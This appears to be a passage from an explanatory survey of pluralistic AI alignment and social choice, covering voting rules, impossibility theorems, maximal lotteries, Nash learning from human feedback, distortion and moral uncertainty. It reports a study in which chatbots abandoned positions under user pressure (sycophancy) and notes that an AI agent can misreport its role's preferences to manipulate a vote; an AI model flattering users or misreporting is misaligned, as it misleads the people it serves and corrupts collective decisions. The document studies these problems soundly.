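Steerability is harder to test, because a model may change its answers on request without coming any closer to the people it is supposed to represent. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing the model's answers with the group's real answers before and after steering, and including questions on which groups hardly differ, to check whether the model exaggerates differences. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, measured which political positions a model will argue for at all. Most of the models they audited were left-leaning and liberal by default and would also argue for more extreme positions of that kind, but would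 not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for liberal ones on the economic right. The range of positions that Meta's Llama models would argue for widened from version 2 to version 4.

Researchers assess distributional pluralism by comparing a model's answer frequencies with survey results. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), for example, uses 2,088 multiple-choice questions from international surveys, which give 28,763 question-country pairs. A good overall match can be misleading. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures is wrong about both groups but still correctly predicts that half of the whole population will choose A. In another case, a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0% where people's answers are split 70%, 20% and 10%. Only a tenth of the probability is misplaced,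 but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten would choose.

### Where several views are useful

When the user is going to make the decision, the AI often should not make it for them. The patient with chronic pain, for example, may have information about her job and savings that the chatbot lacks. Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton answers for advice, where one confident opinion can sway people too easily. Steerable models suit writing assistants and other personal tools, and distributional models are useful for testing a survey before sending it to real people. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling from their ensemble for stories, images and recommendations, because people who ask for ten story ideas want ten different ones.

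In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) also argue that a single polished answer looks complete and leaves readers little to compare or question. They propose interfaces that show several characters with different opinions side by side, so that users have to weigh the opinions themselves. The argument is plausible, but the paper is a literature review, not an experiment. They also note that researchers have mostly tested pluralistic systems with automated measures or expert ratings, seldom with real users.

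### Drawing a policy by lot

The scheduling agent can't leave the choice to a user. It could apply the distributional mode to its actions by picking one role at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and adopting that role's first choice. The probabilities are then 4/9 for A, 2/9 for B and 3/9 for C. The clinical role's expected score is 4/9 × 10 + 2/9 × 6 + 3/9 × 0, or about 5.78.

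| Perspective | Expected score from the draw | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical role | 5.78 | 6 |
| Patient advocacy | 4.89 | 5 |
| Institution | 4.22 | 6 |

Every perspective prefers B to the draw. The draw uses only first choices, so it gives B a low chance even though B is the only policy that no role ranks last. A perfectly calibrated ensemble would not prevent this, since the first ensemble above produces exactly these chances.

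Unlike the weighted sum, this comparison doesn't need a common unit, because each role compares only its own scores. It assumes that the roles judge a gamble by its expected score. A clinical role willing to take risks for its favourite policy might prefer the draw. The margins are also narrow. If the clinical role scored B at 5.7 instead of 6, it would very slightly prefer the draw, and the roles would no longer all prefer B. Nothing in proportional sampling prevents it from passing over a compromise that every role prefers, though it doesn't always do so.

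The draw gives each perspective a chance in proportion to its weight, so no majority can permanently shut out a minority. No role can gain by lying about its first choice, because its answer matters only when the draw selects it. If the agent drew again for every appointment, it would follow policy A for about 400 of 900 appointments, C for 300 and B for 200, and luck would largely even out for the roles. But later draws would not help a patient who had missed an early appointment because of one draw. Sorensen and colleagues also caution that randomness is undesirable where a system's behaviour needs tight control. Other lotteries, such as maximal lotteries, use more of each ranking than the first choice.

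### Agreeing with whoever is speaking

Even in conversation, individual users may not see the variety across a chatbot's many answers. Suppose half of a chatbot's users hold one view, half hold the opposite, and the chatbot agrees with each of them. Its answers match the population perfectly, but no user hears the other side. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka make this argument in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. They see *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the person speaking, as the main failure of today's assistants. Training on human preferences encourages it because people tend to reward agreement. In the hospital, such an assistant would praise policy A to the doctors and policy C to the patient advocate.

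To measure this, they wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a claim involving a contested value and then insists on it without offering new evidence. Three independent coders judged the model's second answer on three points: whether it presented its view as one among several, whether it named the considerations on the other side, and whether any change of position rested on a reason. The score is the product of the three marks, so a zero on any one makes the score zero.

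| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position that rested on a reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that gave in to pressure | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average score, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Both models kept their positions most often on checkable claims and gave in most often on interpersonal and professional questions. This matters for value conflicts because facts usually can't settle them.

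The researchers call the study illustrative, and the exact percentages deserve little weight. In a third of the conversations the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it was not always a fault. The coders also had to count unclear cases as the model giving in, which probably makes the models look worse than they were, although the paper says this rule has the opposite effect. Newer versions of both models now exist. But *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the basic finding. It compared models' answers with the range of claims in real online discussions, and found that models covered systematically less of that range once the user had revealed a belief.

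### From listing views to coordinating roles

Ratto and colleagues object to diversification more generally because a set of views does not contain a way of deciding between them. They also criticise each mode separately. A list of reasonable views has no clear boundary, goes out of date and hides the social positions that the views come from. Copying a population's opinions leaves open which population to copy, and it can reproduce the inequalities that shaped those opinions. Steering assumes that the person in control already knows which values should win, but often the parties still have to work that out.

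Their alternative draws on three social theorists. From George Herbert Mead they take the idea that people act on the expectations attached to positions in society, so a system should represent roles and not loose opinions. A role has six parts, shown here with invented details for the hospital's clinical role:

| Part of the role | Clinical role in the hospital |
|---|---|
| The position it represents | The doctors responsible for triage |
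| The domain where it is relevant | Offering freed appointments |
| Its obligations and constraints | Protect patients from avoidable harm |
| The evidence it may use | Medical records and clinical guidelines |
| Its relation to other roles | Can object to the institution's quotas but not change them |
| When it must defer, challenge or escalate | Alerts a doctor if symptoms suggest an emergency |

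The proposal draws on Jürgen Habermas's idea that people coordinate by giving and testing reasons. Its deliberative system therefore has four elements: agents with different roles, a protocol for their exchanges, a fixed format for arguments (such as claim, evidence and rebuttal), and a rule for ending the discussion. The proposal also draws on Pierre Bourdieu's work on power in social fields to argue that the system should weight positions by expertise and fairness as well as by number of supporters, and disclose where each contribution came from. The system may exclude views that violate safety or people's rights, but it should state what it excluded and why.

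In the example of the patient with chronic pain who can't afford more time off work, the clinical role argues for a reassessment, the patient advocate points to the cost of extra visits, and the institutional role reserves urgent appointments for patients who meet set criteria. The roles must answer one another's claims. The system then applies a rule that gives clinical risk priority if there is evidence of possible harm, uses the patient's burdens to choose between the acceptable options, and excludes anything existing policies don't allow. It advises her to ask the clinic for a reassessment through its normal triage process and suggests ways to miss as little work as possible.

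The step that settles this case is an aggregation rule that puts clinical risk ahead of personal burden, although Ratto and colleagues say their framework is not another aggregation rule. The hospital's policy B puts them in the same order. The deliberation could still improve the decision by bringing out facts and objections that a rule alone would miss.

The paper reports no experiment, so its claim that coordinated roles do better than varied outputs is supported only by argument. A single model with the same priority rule in its instructions might well give this patient the same advice, so a fair test would have to compare the full system with that model as well as with a list of views.

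## Voting rules, worst-off rules and lotteries

Roles that deliberate still need a rule for the final decision, and a reward model applies one even if its developers didn't intend it to. A designer can instead choose a rule openly, so anyone can check how it treats a given profile. Three well-known rules give the following results in the hospital example.

| Rule | Which option wins | Result in the hospital |
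|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The one with the most first places | A, with 4 of 9 |
| Pairwise majority | The one that beats every other in a two-way vote | B, by 5 to 4 against A and 6 to 3 against C |
| Maximin | The one whose lowest score is highest | B, whose lowest score is 5 |

*Plurality* is simple, and the winner always has more first-choice support than any rival. But it can choose an option that a majority ranks below another. Five of the nine units of weight prefer B to A, and A wins only because those five split between B and C. Conitzer and colleagues point out that nearly identical options also split votes. If four doctors cast the clinical role's votes and divided evenly between two almost identical versions of A, policy C would win with 3 votes, although the clinical role and the institution both rank it last.

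A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. Choosing it protects majorities, since no majority would prefer a different option, but it doesn't protect a permanent minority. If the patient advocate and the institution agreed on every question, they would always outvote the clinical role, however much patient safety was at stake.

*Maximin* protects the worst-off perspective by choosing the policy whose lowest score is highest. It rules out policy A because the patient advocate scores it at 1, however much the other roles gain. People often associate the rule with the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off members of society. Maximin can make every other perspective worse off for a small gain to the lowest-scoring one. A policy that all three roles scored at 5.1 would beat B, although the clinical role and the institution would each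 lose 0.9 points and the patient advocate would gain only 0.1. Maximin also ignores weights. Suppose we add a fourth perspective with a tiny weight that scores A at 1 and the other two policies at 0. The lowest score is now 1 for A and 0 for B and C, so A wins because of the new perspective alone.

A family of rules runs from the weighted sum to a worst-off rule. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) describes it as a way of combining people's values, but the formula also works for the hospital's policies. For each policy, the rule takes the points each role would lose compared with its favourite policy, raises this loss to a power p, multiplies it by the role's weight, and adds up the results. The policy with the lowest total wins. When p is 1, the rule is the same as the weighted sum, and A wins with a total of 29 to B's 31. When p is 2, the patient advocate's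 loss of 9 points under A counts as 81, and B wins by 139 to 245. The winner changes from A to B at a p of about 1.12. As p grows without limit, only the largest single loss matters, which is 9 points for A, 5 for B and 10 for C.

Abia and colleagues suggest a low p when people's values are similar, or when a small group wants to sabotage the process. A high p helps a minority that could never win a vote. Their example is a vote on a city budget, where replacing stairs with ramps matters greatly to a few residents and hardly at all to the rest. Whoever runs the process still has to pick p, and in the hospital example a small difference in p changes the winner.

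### Arrow's theorem

A voting rule that ranks the options would ideally meet four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It produces a complete and consistent order. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If every perspective ranks A above B, the result does too. This is unanimity.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each perspective ranks A against B, and not on where anyone puts C. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

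Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rules that meet all four are dictatorships, in which the result follows one perspective's preferences regardless of the others. Roughly, independence requires the rule to rank each pair of options separately, so the pairwise rankings may not form a consistent order. The only way to guarantee a consistent order for every profile is to follow a single perspective's ranking, which is already consistent.

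Plurality violates independence. Suppose the patient advocate switches to preferring B to C, and so ranks the policies B, C, A. No role's ranking of A against B has changed, but B now beats A by 5 first places to 4. The Borda rule also violates independence, which is why a near-copy of A could change the order of A and B. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence but can fail to produce a consistent order, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. One can also drop the requirement that the rule work for every combination of rankings. For example, pairwise majorities are consistent if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each perspective likes them less the further they are from its favourite.

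The theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so it does not apply to the weighted sum and maximin, which use scores. However, anyone who uses these two rules has to defend comparing units or levels between perspectives. For rules that use only rankings, Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that avoiding dictators and vetoes requires weakening independence, which lets preferences about C affect the order of A and B.

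AI developers also have to work with a sample of judgments, from some people about some questions. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies what a rule can achieve with such a sample. For yes-or-no questions, choosing the behaviour that agrees most often with a large enough sample comes close to the best possible agreement with the whole population. The sample must be larger if the system can choose from a more complex range of behaviours, and halving the acceptable error takes roughly four times as many judgments. But for questions with three or more possible outcomes, Qiu proves impossibility theorems much like Arrow's, so collecting more data does not remove the conflict between the conditions.

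### Perspectives that misreport

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that it is risky to take rankings and scores at face value. If a rule picks a single winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one voter is a dictator or there are situations in which some voter does better by lying. The hospital's profile is such a situation for all four of these rules:

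- Under plurality, the patient advocate can vote for B instead of C. B then wins by 5 to 4, and the advocate gets a policy it scores at 5 instead of 1.
- Under the weighted sum, the patient advocate can report a 6 for B instead of a 5. B's total rises from 51 to 54, just above A's 53.
- Under maximin, the clinical role can report a 0 for B. A then has the highest lowest score, at 1, and wins.
- Under pairwise majority, the clinical role can claim to rank B last. C then beats B by 7 to 2, while A still beats C and B still beats A, so no policy beats all the others. One way to break such a cycle, known as *ranked pairs*, drops the narrowest majority. Here that is B's 5–4 win over A, so A comes first.

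Manipulation is possible even when the voters are moral theories, because whoever writes down a theory's scores can misstate them. Human annotators can also answer dishonestly, and so can an AI agent instructed to get the best result for its role. Manipulating a vote is harder without knowing how the others will vote, but Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on such ignorance, and agents that read one another's positions before voting would lack it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the manipulation of feedback among the five main themes of research on alignment as a social choice problem.

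Taking the median is a partial remedy for dishonest ratings on a single scale. Conitzer and colleagues imagine two evaluators who give an answer a 6 and a third who thinks it deserves a 3. If the system takes the mean, the third evaluator can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting a 0. The median is 6 either way. Under the median, nobody has a reason to lie, provided that each evaluator only wants the result to be as close as possible to their own honest rating.

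### Cycles and maximal lotteries

Cycles can also arise when everyone is honest. Suppose three equally weighted perspectives rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the system picks, two of the three perspectives prefer the same alternative to it. The rankings give no reason to favour any of the options, so any fixed choice is arbitrary.

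A *maximal lottery* avoids the arbitrary choice by picking an option at random, with probabilities that come from a game. Two players each name an option without knowing what the other will name. The first player's payoff is the majority margin, meaning the share of the weight that prefers her option minus the share that prefers her opponent's. The second player loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. These are the first player's payoffs:

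| First player names | Opponent names A | Opponent names B | Opponent names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| B | −1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| C | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

This game has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors. A player who names each option with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent. Any other mixture loses on average to some opponent. For example, if she names A half the time and B and C a quarter each, an opponent who always names C wins an average of 1/12 per round.

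If M(y, z) is the margin of y over z, a lottery p is maximal when, for every other lottery q, the sum of p(y) × q(z) × M(y, z) over all pairs of options is at least zero. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every profile has at least one such lottery, and a computer can find one with linear programming.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the hospital example it always picks B, whereas drawing a role at random gave B a chance of only 2/9. But the maximal lottery does not give minorities a proportional chance. With two options and a 5–4 split, the larger side always wins.

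A maximal lottery also leaves an incentive to lie. If the clinical role claims to rank B last, the maximal lottery for the resulting cycle gives A a probability of 5/9, B 3/9 and C 1/9, which raises the clinical role's expected score from 6 to about 7.6. Drawing a role at random removes this incentive, but it can miss a compromise like B.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model by playing this game with whole models in place of options. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, and scores always have a consistent order, so they cannot represent a cycle. Nash learning instead uses a preference model that takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the language model then trains against opponents made from its own successive versions and learns to produce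 answers that win these comparisons. Training aims for a model that no other model would beat more than half the time. In practice, developers also penalise both players for moving too far from the original model.

With a single prompt, a fixed list of answers and no penalty, the result is exactly the maximal lottery. A model trained on the three-way cycle would therefore give each answer a third of the time. Standard training would instead give all three answers the same reward, because each wins half of its comparisons on average. The trained model would then keep the original model's proportions.

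### How much comparisons can hide

Maximal lotteries and Borda both ignore how strongly people feel. *Distortion* measures how much benefit can be lost as a result. It is the highest average benefit that any choice could achieve, divided by the average benefit of the method's choice, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of the benefit that was possible. In the hospital example, B has a weighted score of 51 and A has 53, so a rule that picks B from the rankings falls only about 4% short of the best total.

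Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the distortion of different training methods. They assume that each answer gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and that people choose between answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities. If answer y benefits a person by d more than answer z, the person chooses y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ηd)). The higher η is, the more reliably people choose what is better for them. But a high η also hides how strong their preferences are, because people who care a little choose almost as reliably as people who care a lot.

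| η | Picks an answer that is better by 0.3 | Picks an answer that is better by 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Proven upper limit for standard reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 82% | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 95% | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When η is large, the best possible guarantee is about η/2, and Nash learning achieves it. The worst case for standard reward training is at least about η and at most on the order of η². These figures assume unlimited data and no penalty for moving away from the original model. The lower limit of η/2 also assumes each person makes only one comparison, though it still holds for Borda and maximal lotteries when people make more.

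Some loss is unavoidable, as an example with η = 5 shows. Suppose that about 20 people in 100 get a benefit of 1 from answer a and nothing from any other answer, while the other 80 get nothing from a and 0.1 from each of the others. Answer a then wins about half of its comparisons, because the 20 choose it almost every time and the 80, whose preference against it is mild, often choose it by chance. All the other answers tie with one another. The data therefore look about the same as if everyone were indifferent between the answers, even though a has an average benefit of 0.2 and the others 0.08. A method that uses these data has to guess, and with a long list of answers it will almost always miss a.

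Gölz and colleagues show in a few steps that Nash learning loses no more than the unavoidable minimum. Their proof uses the function s(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−ηd)) − ½, the amount by which a person's probability of choosing an answer exceeds one half.

1. The curve s(d) is steepest at d = 0, where its slope is η/4, and it flattens as d grows. Its average slope between 0 and 1 is s(1).
2. It follows that s(u − v) ≤ (η/4)u − s(1)v for any two benefits u and v between 0 and 1.
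3. Let u be the benefit of the trained model's answer and v that of the best possible model's answer, and average over people and answers. The trained model wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent, so the average of s(u − v) is at least zero.
4. The average of v is therefore at most (η/4)/s(1) times the average of u. For large η, s(1) is almost ½, and the ratio is about η/2.

The proof for standard training has to apply the inequality twice, which squares the factor. The Borda winner does well against a randomly drawn answer but may lose to the best one.

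The gap widens when the trained model has to stay close to the original. Suppose that most of the data compare other answers with a popular answer c, which the original model hardly ever gives. Answer b can then earn a higher reward than answer a by beating c slightly more often, even if a benefits people far more on average. Since training cannot make c common, it can effectively only favor a or b, and it favors b because b has the higher reward. In such cases, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with η, or without limit if pairs are selected unevenly enough, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. The same theory applies to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' comparisons, where the top model could in principle be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

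These results concern worst cases and average benefit, so a method with low distortion can still neglect the worst-off. One comparison per person doesn't provide enough information to prevent this. Halpern and colleagues explain that a population in which nobody cares about the choice can produce the same data as one split between two halves that strongly disagree. No training method can therefore apply maximin to such data.

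A system can do better if it has some information about its users. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the model give different groups different mixtures of answers. If the groups don't overlap, developers can train one model for each. Many overlapping groups produce too many combinations for this, so the paper proposes an algorithm that trains a single model and extends the best possible guarantee to every group at once. It was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The test was small, but it suggests that typical losses may be much lower than the worst case. The hospital could not use this method for its waiting list, because the same policy must apply to everyone.

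### Consistent roles, inconsistent majorities

Many decisions depend on several judgments, and the majority positions on those judgments can be inconsistent even when each perspective is consistent. Suppose all three roles agree that the scheduling agent should call a patient early if, and only if, the patient's risk is high and an early visit would reduce it.

| Role and weight | Is the risk high? | Would an early visit reduce it? | Call the patient early? |
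|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical role, 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patient advocacy, 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Institution, 2 | No | Yes | No |

Perspectives with seven of the nine units of weight judge that the risk is high, and perspectives with six judge that an early visit would reduce it. But perspectives with five units vote against calling the patient. This conflict is an example of the *discursive dilemma*. Conitzer and colleagues cite Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2002 work on the problem as a warning about naive ways of combining judgments.

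If the agent takes votes on the two premises and derives the conclusion from them, it calls the patient against the wishes of a majority. If it takes a vote only on the conclusion, it follows the majority but cannot justify the decision with the majority views on the premises. A system that has to explain its decisions therefore has a reason to vote on the premises. But voting on the premises also gives advocates a reason to lie. If the patient advocate falsely denied that the risk was high, only four of nine would accept the first premise, and the agent would not call. With rubrics, too, voting on each criterion separately can lead to a different verdict than voting on the answer as a whole.

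### Combining value systems

Combining people's values is even harder than combining their choices. Abia and colleagues define a *value system* as a set of values with an order of importance. They represent the meaning of each value by two functions, one that scores performing an action in a given context from −1 to 1 and another that scores not performing it. For someone who witnesses a road accident, for instance, the functions for benevolence give helping a positive score and not helping a negative one.

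A voting rule can combine rankings of values, but not different interpretations of the same value. In an example from Abia and colleagues, two people both put security first, but one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. If they score carrying a gun at +0.9 and −0.9, the mean is 0. The combined value system then ranks security first but is neutral on carrying a gun, which is neither person's position. The hospital's roles could likewise agree that fairness matters most, while the clinical role takes fairness to mean treating the sickest first and the institution takes it to mean applying the same procedure to everyone.

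To get round this, the group can agree on the meaning of each value before ranking them, or split a contested value in two, such as public security and private security. It can leave out values on which interpretations differ too widely. If people fall into distinct camps, it can use several value systems instead of one. Abia and colleagues also propose choosing the combined value system whose decisions differ least from those that the individual value systems would recommend. This method compares what the system does, which is what people care about in the end, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many possible actions. They knew of only one existing method for combining value systems, and it had not been designed for any particular use, so these are untested ideas for research.

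### The case for explicit rules and its critics

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to build explicit rules into training. In one of their designs, a jury ranks several answers to each prompt, and developers combine the rankings with a stated voting rule and train the reward model on the result. In another, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. Developers then simulate the ratings of a representative sample of the population and combine them with a stated rule, either during training or each time a user asks a question. The rankings could also come from written principles, with one ranking for each principle. Conitzer and colleagues expect such designs to be fairer, catch more factual errors and win wider acceptance, but they present no experiments to show this. The simulated ratings are also reliable only if the model's predictions are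 accurate.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that a fair procedure can still produce bad norms, noting that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. It supports transparent public procedures but distinguishes a procedure's legitimacy from the quality of its results. It also argues that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever people the annotation budget happened to cover. This criticism applies more to current training than to Conitzer and colleagues, who ask developers to decide openly whose feedback to collect.

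Other critics question the case for democratic input more generally. According to *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), anyone who claims that people are better off with a say must compare democratic procedures with the best version of rule by experts, and must explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. Anyone who appeals to the wisdom of crowds also needs evidence that its assumptions hold for AI alignment. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a body of work by researchers who consider aggregation too narrow, because democratic control also requires continuing oversight and deliberation about values that change over time.

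The most fundamental criticism concerns preferences themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people adapt their preferences to what is available. A patient who has only known long waits may rate a poor service as acceptable, and no voting rule can correct for that. Annotators also usually judge something specific, such as how well an answer follows instructions, so a reward learned from their choices may not carry over to other situations. The paper accepts reward models for narrow tasks, but for more general systems it recommends standards that suit the system's role and that the people affected have negotiated and accepted. In the hospital, people in each role would negotiate what counts as good scheduling instead of voting on policies. But negotiations can fail, and how much each group will concede depends on what it would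 get without an agreement.

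## Weighing moral theories and bargaining between them

A single person can face this kind of conflict too. Someone may find utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, more convincing than its rivals and still think that a theory based on duties could be right. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*, and they call the probability a person gives to a theory her *credence* in it. Designers can similarly give an AI system several moral theories with credences that add up to 1, and they can base those credences on their own beliefs or on a survey of the people affected.

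The hospital's profile can describe such a case if each role stands for a moral theory. The clinical role stands for a theory that prioritizes preventing serious harm, patient advocacy for one that prioritizes relieving the heaviest burdens, and the institution for one that values equal treatment under fixed rules. Dividing the weights by their sum, nine, gives credences of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9.

### Expected choiceworthiness

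An option's *choiceworthiness* according to a theory is how strongly the theory favours it, all things considered. The most popular proposal for handling moral uncertainty is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*, which for an option a is

EC(a) = C₁ × W₁(a) + C₂ × W₂(a) + … + Cₙ × Wₙ(a),

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Wᵢ(a) is that theory's score for a. This is the weighted sum again, with credences as weights. It gives policy A about 5.9, B 5.7 and C 3.8.

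The main argument for maximizing expected choiceworthiness is that it treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, where most decision theorists also multiply values by probabilities and add them up. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a person with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. If she only slightly prefers the taste of meat, avoiding it seems wise, and maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives the same result. Under a rival rule, which follows the theory with the highest credence, she should eat the meat. The rival rule's result would also reverse if she came to see the permissive theory as two theories with 30% credence each.

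### Theories without a common scale

Adding up scores from different moral theories requires a common unit, which the theories may not have. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives the example of an absolutist theory that only sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, and a version of utilitarianism that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. It is hard to say how many units of well-being equal one forbidden act.

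Some philosophers reply that all theories can share one universal scale of choiceworthiness. Others would infer a scale from people's judgments, for example by asking experts what to do in many cases of moral uncertainty and finding the exchange rate between theories that best fits their answers.

A third reply is to give every theory the same spread of scores. *Normalizing by variance* subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores, then divides the results by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from the average. This takes every option into account, while stretching each role's scores to run from 0 to 10 considers only the best and the worst. In the hospital example, the standard deviations are 4.1 for the clinical role, 3.7 for the patient advocate and 1.7 for the institution. With the weights of 4, 3 and 2, B now wins with a score of 2.34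 to A's 1.80.

The result can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose somebody proposes policy D, which works like A but gives patients only an hour's notice. The roles score it at 5, 0 and 0, so all three prefer both A and B to it. Adding D raises the institution's standard deviation to 2.4 and lowers the clinical role's to 3.6, which gives the institution less influence and the clinical role more. A now beats B by 4.52 to 3.91. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that one can prevent this by measuring the spread only over options that no other option beats unanimously. This excludes D, so B wins again.

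### Fanaticism

Even with a common scale, one theory can dominate the decision because it assigns enormous stakes to the options. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. The right room contains a collapsed person, and the left contains either four people or nobody, with equal probability. The robot's utilitarian theory favours the left room, where the expected number of people saved is two, and scores left at −1 and right at −2. Its deontological (duty-based) theory forbids abandoning someone in plain danger, and scores left at −10,000 and right at −1,000.

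The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism. The expected choiceworthiness of the left room is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99, and the right room's is −11.98, so the robot goes right. It would still go right at any credence in deontology above about 1 in 9,000, which critics call *fanaticism*.

Normalizing by variance would make the robot go left, because the theories would then have equal spreads and utilitarianism has far more credence. But Szabo and colleagues argue that differences of this size are part of what the theories claim and can't simply be normalized away. International law, for instance, forbids torture whatever the consequences. They propose two other rules. One, the trimmed average, discards the most extreme scores before averaging. The other compares options by their weighted median, the score at which the credences, summed from the lowest score up, reach one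 half. They prove that expected choiceworthiness is fanatical in the strongest sense, that the trimmed average is less so, and that the median is not fanatical at all.

The robot also goes left under the median, but the median ignores stakes that we may want to count. With only two theories, it always matches the theory with more than half the credence, so the person in the earlier example would eat the meat. Both new rules also assume that the theories already share a scale.

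Some philosophers doubt that fanaticism is a mistake. It also arises with uncertainty about facts, where a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can dominate an expected-value calculation. People who find this unacceptable can put an upper limit on value or give no credence to outlandish theories. But a rule that never lets small probabilities of huge stakes decide can be too timid, because it may rule out accepting a slightly lower chance of a benefit even when the benefit would be vastly larger. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether fanaticism is wrong.

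### Theories that vote

When moral theories share no scale, each theory's influence could depend only on its credence, not on the size of its numbers. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) call this principle *proportional say* in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, and they built two kinds of agent around it. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Their agents have a separate reward for each moral theory and choose their actions by a voting procedure.

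In *Nash voting*, a separate learning program represents each theory, and all the programs receive equal budgets of influence. At every step, each program casts votes of any size for or against the available actions. The procedure multiplies each program's votes by the credence in its theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The procedure then reduces each program's budget according to the votes it cast. The programs train against one another until, ideally, none can do better by changing only its own strategy, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

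The tests used small simulated worlds based on the trolley problem. An out-of-control trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can flip a switch to send it to a side track, where it will hit one person. Under utilitarianism all the victims count, while under the deontological theory only those whom the agent harms by acting count. Flipping the switch should become more attractive as X grows, but under Nash voting the theory with the higher credence won regardless of X. Each program had only one decision to influence, so it used its whole budget however little was at stake. When an episode consisted of two consecutive trolley problems, with the stakes of the second unknown, the programs saved some of their budget if the first problem was minor, and X began to affect the decision.

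Another world includes a compromise option. Two people are on the side track, and the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Flip the switch | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

If X is large, flipping the switch is nearly the best action for utilitarianism and avoids the worst outcome for deontology. Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never chose this compromise, because the program with the higher credence could always get its preferred action chosen. The agent sometimes compromised when the programs did not know during training which theory they would face, so tactical voting explains part of the failure to compromise.

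*Variance voting* prevents tactical voting. The system learns each action's expected long-run value under each theory, normalizes these estimates by their average variance over the situations the agent meets, and uses the results as votes. Agents using this method responded to X and flipped the switch when the two credences were fairly similar. For example, if X is 10 and we normalize over these three actions alone, flipping the switch wins for any credence in utilitarianism between about 23% and 88%.

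But variance voting reacted to irrelevant options in much the same way as the hospital did to policy D. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. It is never the best option under either theory. But compared with 300 victims, the difference between one victim and X is small, so the utilitarian votes became weaker, and in many cases the agent did nothing where it had previously flipped the switch. Nash voting did not have this problem, though its training was often unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman do not name a best method. They expect any method to lack some desirable property, as Arrow's theorem suggests, and their tests were too simple to show which property would matter most in a real system.

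### The moral parliament

In these experiments, the theories can influence the decision only through votes, because the programs can't make deals. The philosopher Bostrom (2009) had earlier suggested a *moral parliament*, which he called "a kind of metaphor", where bargaining is possible. Each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate before they vote. They can win support on an issue that matters greatly under their theory by giving way on others.

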